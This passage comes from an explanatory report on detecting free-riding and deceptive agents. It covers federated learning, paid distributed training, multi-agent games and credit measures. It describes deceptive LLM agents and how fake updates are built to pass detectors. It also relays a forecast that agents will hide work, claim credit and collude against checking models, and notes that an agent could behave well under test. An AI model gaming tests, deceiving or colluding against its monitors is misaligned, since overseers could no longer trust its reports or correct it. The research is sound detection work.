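The written reasoning may also reveal more than these results suggest, because that classifier used only single words and word pairs. All the agents ran on one small model, and the deceivers got their character from a prompt. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models but rarely for a competitor's.

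### Behaviour over many rounds

One selfish move is weak evidence of an agent's strategy, but a long record can be enough to identify it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared each agent's moves with those that well-known strategies would have made in the same games. The deceptive agents' moves resembled "always defect", with or without messages. Neutral agents' moves resembled strict versions of tit-for-tat without messages and more forgiving versions with messages.

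This comparison works only if the agent's partners vary their behaviour. Tit-for-tat makes the same moves as "always cooperate" when its partner never defects, and the same moves as "always defect" from the second round on when its partner always defects. A cooperative agent stuck among free-riders could therefore look like one of them. Pairing it with a partner that keeps cooperating for a few rounds would reveal the difference.

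A language model can also search the record for suspicious conduct. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* tested this on the conversations and decisions of a real team of people and AI agents over 25 rounds. The models could identify malicious behaviour as it happened, without task-specific information. However, malicious behaviour is not always parasitic, since a saboteur may gain nothing from the damage.

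### Fake work in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. For example, hospitals could use it to learn from each other's patients without exchanging records. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. Every client gets the improved model, so a client can save computing time by skipping the training and sending a fake update.

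Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study this problem. The simplest fake is a set of random numbers. A better one uses the last two versions of the shared model. If M is the model, j is the round and η is the size of the server's step, then

M(j) = M(j−1) − η × average update in round j−1

A free-rider can subtract M(j) from M(j−1), which gives η times the average update from the previous round, and submit the result as its own update. Since this update resembles the honest ones, checking whether it makes the model less accurate will probably not expose the free-rider.

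Lin and colleagues tested several detectors on 100 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. One detector flagged updates that a neural network reproduced poorly, but the network reproduced a random fake with small values better than any other update. A more elaborate detector caught the random fakes but missed recycled updates when η was small. Also using the spread of each update's values solved this problem when there was one free-rider. With 20 free-riders that added noise to their recycled updates, no threshold separated all of them from the honest clients.

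Those free-riders cheated in every round. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studies clients that start honestly and stop working later. In an existing detection method, each client counts how often each weight in one layer of the model changes by more than the average amount during training. Honest training produces a range of counts, while a client that invents only the final result typically gets either zero or the maximum for each weight. But the method adds up the counts over all rounds, so a few honest rounds at the start can hide later free-riding. A client can also fake the training step by step to make its counts look more natural.

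Nakamura's method examines each round separately:

1. The server works out what the counts would look like if a client had recycled the last two models, and measures how closely each client's counts match.
2. It measures how much each client's counts differ from the other clients' counts.
3. It uses the two scores to divide the clients into two groups, but only if there is a clear gap between them.
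4. It flags the more unusual group if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

The two scores catch different kinds of faking. In a test on income data, the second score alone caught every client that added noise to the current model but none that faked the training step by step. The first score alone did almost the reverse.

The main tests used ten clients, one of which stopped training after two rounds. Nakamura reports the F1 score, which combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of flags that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings and 0.86 in the other. Most of the errors in that setting came from one run, in which an honest client's counts happened to look like recycled work.

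The method raised many more false alarms when there were no free-riders. It flagged 8.8% of honest clients on one dataset and 9.7% on another, or nearly one client per round. With one free-rider among the ten, Nakamura's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less. One likely reason is that the threshold for the second score is always just below the highest score in the round, so at least one client exceeds it even if all are honest. Leaving out the flagged clients' updates barely affected the model's accuracy, but a false alarm would matter more if the client also lost its payment.

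Free-riders can also exaggerate how much data they have. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated a client that copied a very small dataset until it was as large as the average client's. A system that rewards clients by the amount of data they have would not detect the copying. Estimating contributions from the clients' updates picked out this client from a group of five, though less reliably early in training.

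All these methods require the server to see individual updates or information about them. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their total, which protects privacy but makes free-riders much harder to find.

### Paying strangers to train a model

Detection is harder when anyone can join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in this way and paid participants in digital tokens. Their system, Gauntlet, tests a sample of updates in each round by measuring the model's loss, which is its error in predicting text:

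score = loss before the update − loss after the update

Participants could see each other's updates, so a free-rider could copy a good one and still get a high score. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own batch of text and checks whether the update helps more on that batch than on random text. An update trained on the batch should usually pass, while a copied one should pass only about half the time, and the difference becomes clear over many rounds. A participant could still copy an update and add a little training on its own batch, which might be enough to pass.

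Gauntlet also discourages people from joining under many names. Payment rises with the square of a participant's score, after an adjustment for the lowest score in the group. Someone who could score 10 under one name, or 1 under each of ten names, would earn a weight of 100 with the one name and a total of 10 with the ten. The rule needs no proof of identity, but it pays small honest participants much less per unit of work than large ones.

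*Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

### Swapping one agent in a group

An invasion test measures how a type of agent affects a population before that type spreads. The tester runs a group of one type, replaces one member with an agent of another type, and compares everyone's payoffs. The new type can spread if the newcomer earns more than the residents, and it harms the residents if they earn less than they did before.

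Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran such tests in their apple-harvesting game, where a lone deceiver earned far more than its hosts. When agents could send messages, three neutral residents earned 1.21 apples a round each with a deceptive newcomer and 2.07 with a benevolent one. The benevolent newcomer earned 2.17, also slightly more than the residents, so earning more than the residents does not prove that a newcomer is a parasite.

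A test with one newcomer also shows only what happens while its type is rare. The deceiver earned 7.87 apples a round among neutral agents, but when three of the four agents were deceptive, each deceiver earned less than half as much. The result depends on the residents and the game, since deceivers did badly in the two-player game. An agent that recognises the test could behave well until it is deployed.

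### A parasitism index

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2026), in *Parasitic Masquerade*, propose an index for whole populations of people and machines. They simulated expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Only people could observe the environment, so the machines had to learn about it from them. The index combines extraction, which is how strongly people's knowledge feeds into the machines, with reliance:

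reliance = machines' influence / (machines' influence + other people's influence)

If machines have an influence of 0.6 on a person and other people have an influence of 0.2, for example, reliance is 0.75.

In the parasitic scenario, casual users began knowing little and ended knowing a lot, and people became more certain about their environment than in the mutually beneficial scenario. Hu-Bolz and Stovold argue that this only looks like healthy learning, because the machines drove it. So they also measured how much each side changed when they removed the links between people and machines. People influenced machines more than machines influenced people, and the gap was wider in the parasitic scenario.

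But the simulation does not show that the casual users were worse off. In its equations, beliefs can move only towards the truth or towards complete ignorance, so people who became more certain also became better informed. The extraction did not emerge by itself, because the researchers created the parasitic scenario through their choice of settings, such as a stronger machine influence on casual users. The index was also high when machines colluded with each other, although people's beliefs hardly changed. It seems to measure dependence more than harm, and people can depend heavily on something that helps them, such as a good doctor. To show parasitism, the index would have to predict that people do better without the machines.

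### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags if parasites are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are parasites, and a detector catches 90% of parasites but also flags 5% of the other agents. It catches 18 parasites and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 others, so only 18 of the 67 flagged agents, or 27%, are parasites.

| Parasites among 1,000 agents | False-alarm rate | Agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are parasites |
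|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 200 | 5% | 220 | 82% |

Removing all 67 agents would mean losing 49 harmless ones to get rid of 18 parasites. If the 49 are as useful as the average agent, removing them all is worthwhile only if each parasite does more than 2.7 times as much harm as each of the 49 does good.

A detector that takes little compute is better for deciding which agents to examine more closely. If each agent needs 59 replays, as the reviewer did in the earlier example, testing the 67 flagged agents takes about 4,000 replays, compared with 59,000 for all 1,000 agents.

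Repeating the same check is less helpful, because a harmless agent that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again for the same reason. If the false alarms were independent, a second check would clear all but two or three of the 49 harmless agents and still flag 16 of the 18 parasites. Frequent checks also raise the chance that an honest agent is flagged at least once. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance passes 50% after 14 independent checks.

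### Specialists and reserves

False alarms are most likely to affect agents that do unusual work. In federated learning, a hospital that treats a rare disease may send updates that look unlike everyone else's but contain information no other client can provide. Nakamura acknowledges that detection can get worse when clients' data differ greatly. Excluding the hospital would make the model worse for the patients who most need its data.

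Reserves, such as the idle ants, have the opposite problem, since they have little work to show on an ordinary day. An operator can test them by creating the situation they are there for instead of waiting for it. Planting a known error in the work quickly shows whether a reviewer is paying attention. For other reserves, the operator can take a busy agent offline for a short time and see whether the reserve takes over.

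### When agents learn to look useful

Detection becomes harder once agents can gain by looking useful. Anderson predicted in August 2026 that if developers reward agents for their measured share of a team's work, the agents will have an incentive to free-ride, claim undeserved credit and hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see each other's code might make their own changes harder to follow.

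Anderson argues that adding another AI model to look for such behaviour will not solve the problem. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, training will push agents to do it more subtly or to collude against the model that checks them. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but the history of federated learning gives it some support. As detectors improved, fake updates went from random numbers to step-by-step imitations of training. However, researchers designed those fakes to test the detectors, so they show that such evasion is possible but not that agents will learn it by themselves.

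Rerunning the task with agents removed makes false claims less useful, because removing an agent that only claims credit does not change the result. But this method can also raise the score of an agent that makes itself hard to replace. In the earlier example, workers A and B can replace each other. If A hides information that B needs, the team still succeeds when both are present but now fails without A. A's leave-one-out value rises from 0 to 1 and its Shapley value from 1/2 to 1, although the team does no better and has lost its backup.

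Developers can reduce this incentive by rewarding the team's result and using individual measures only for occasional audits. But a shared reward can also produce lazy agents, as it did in the football example, so developers have to choose between risking idleness and risking competition for credit.
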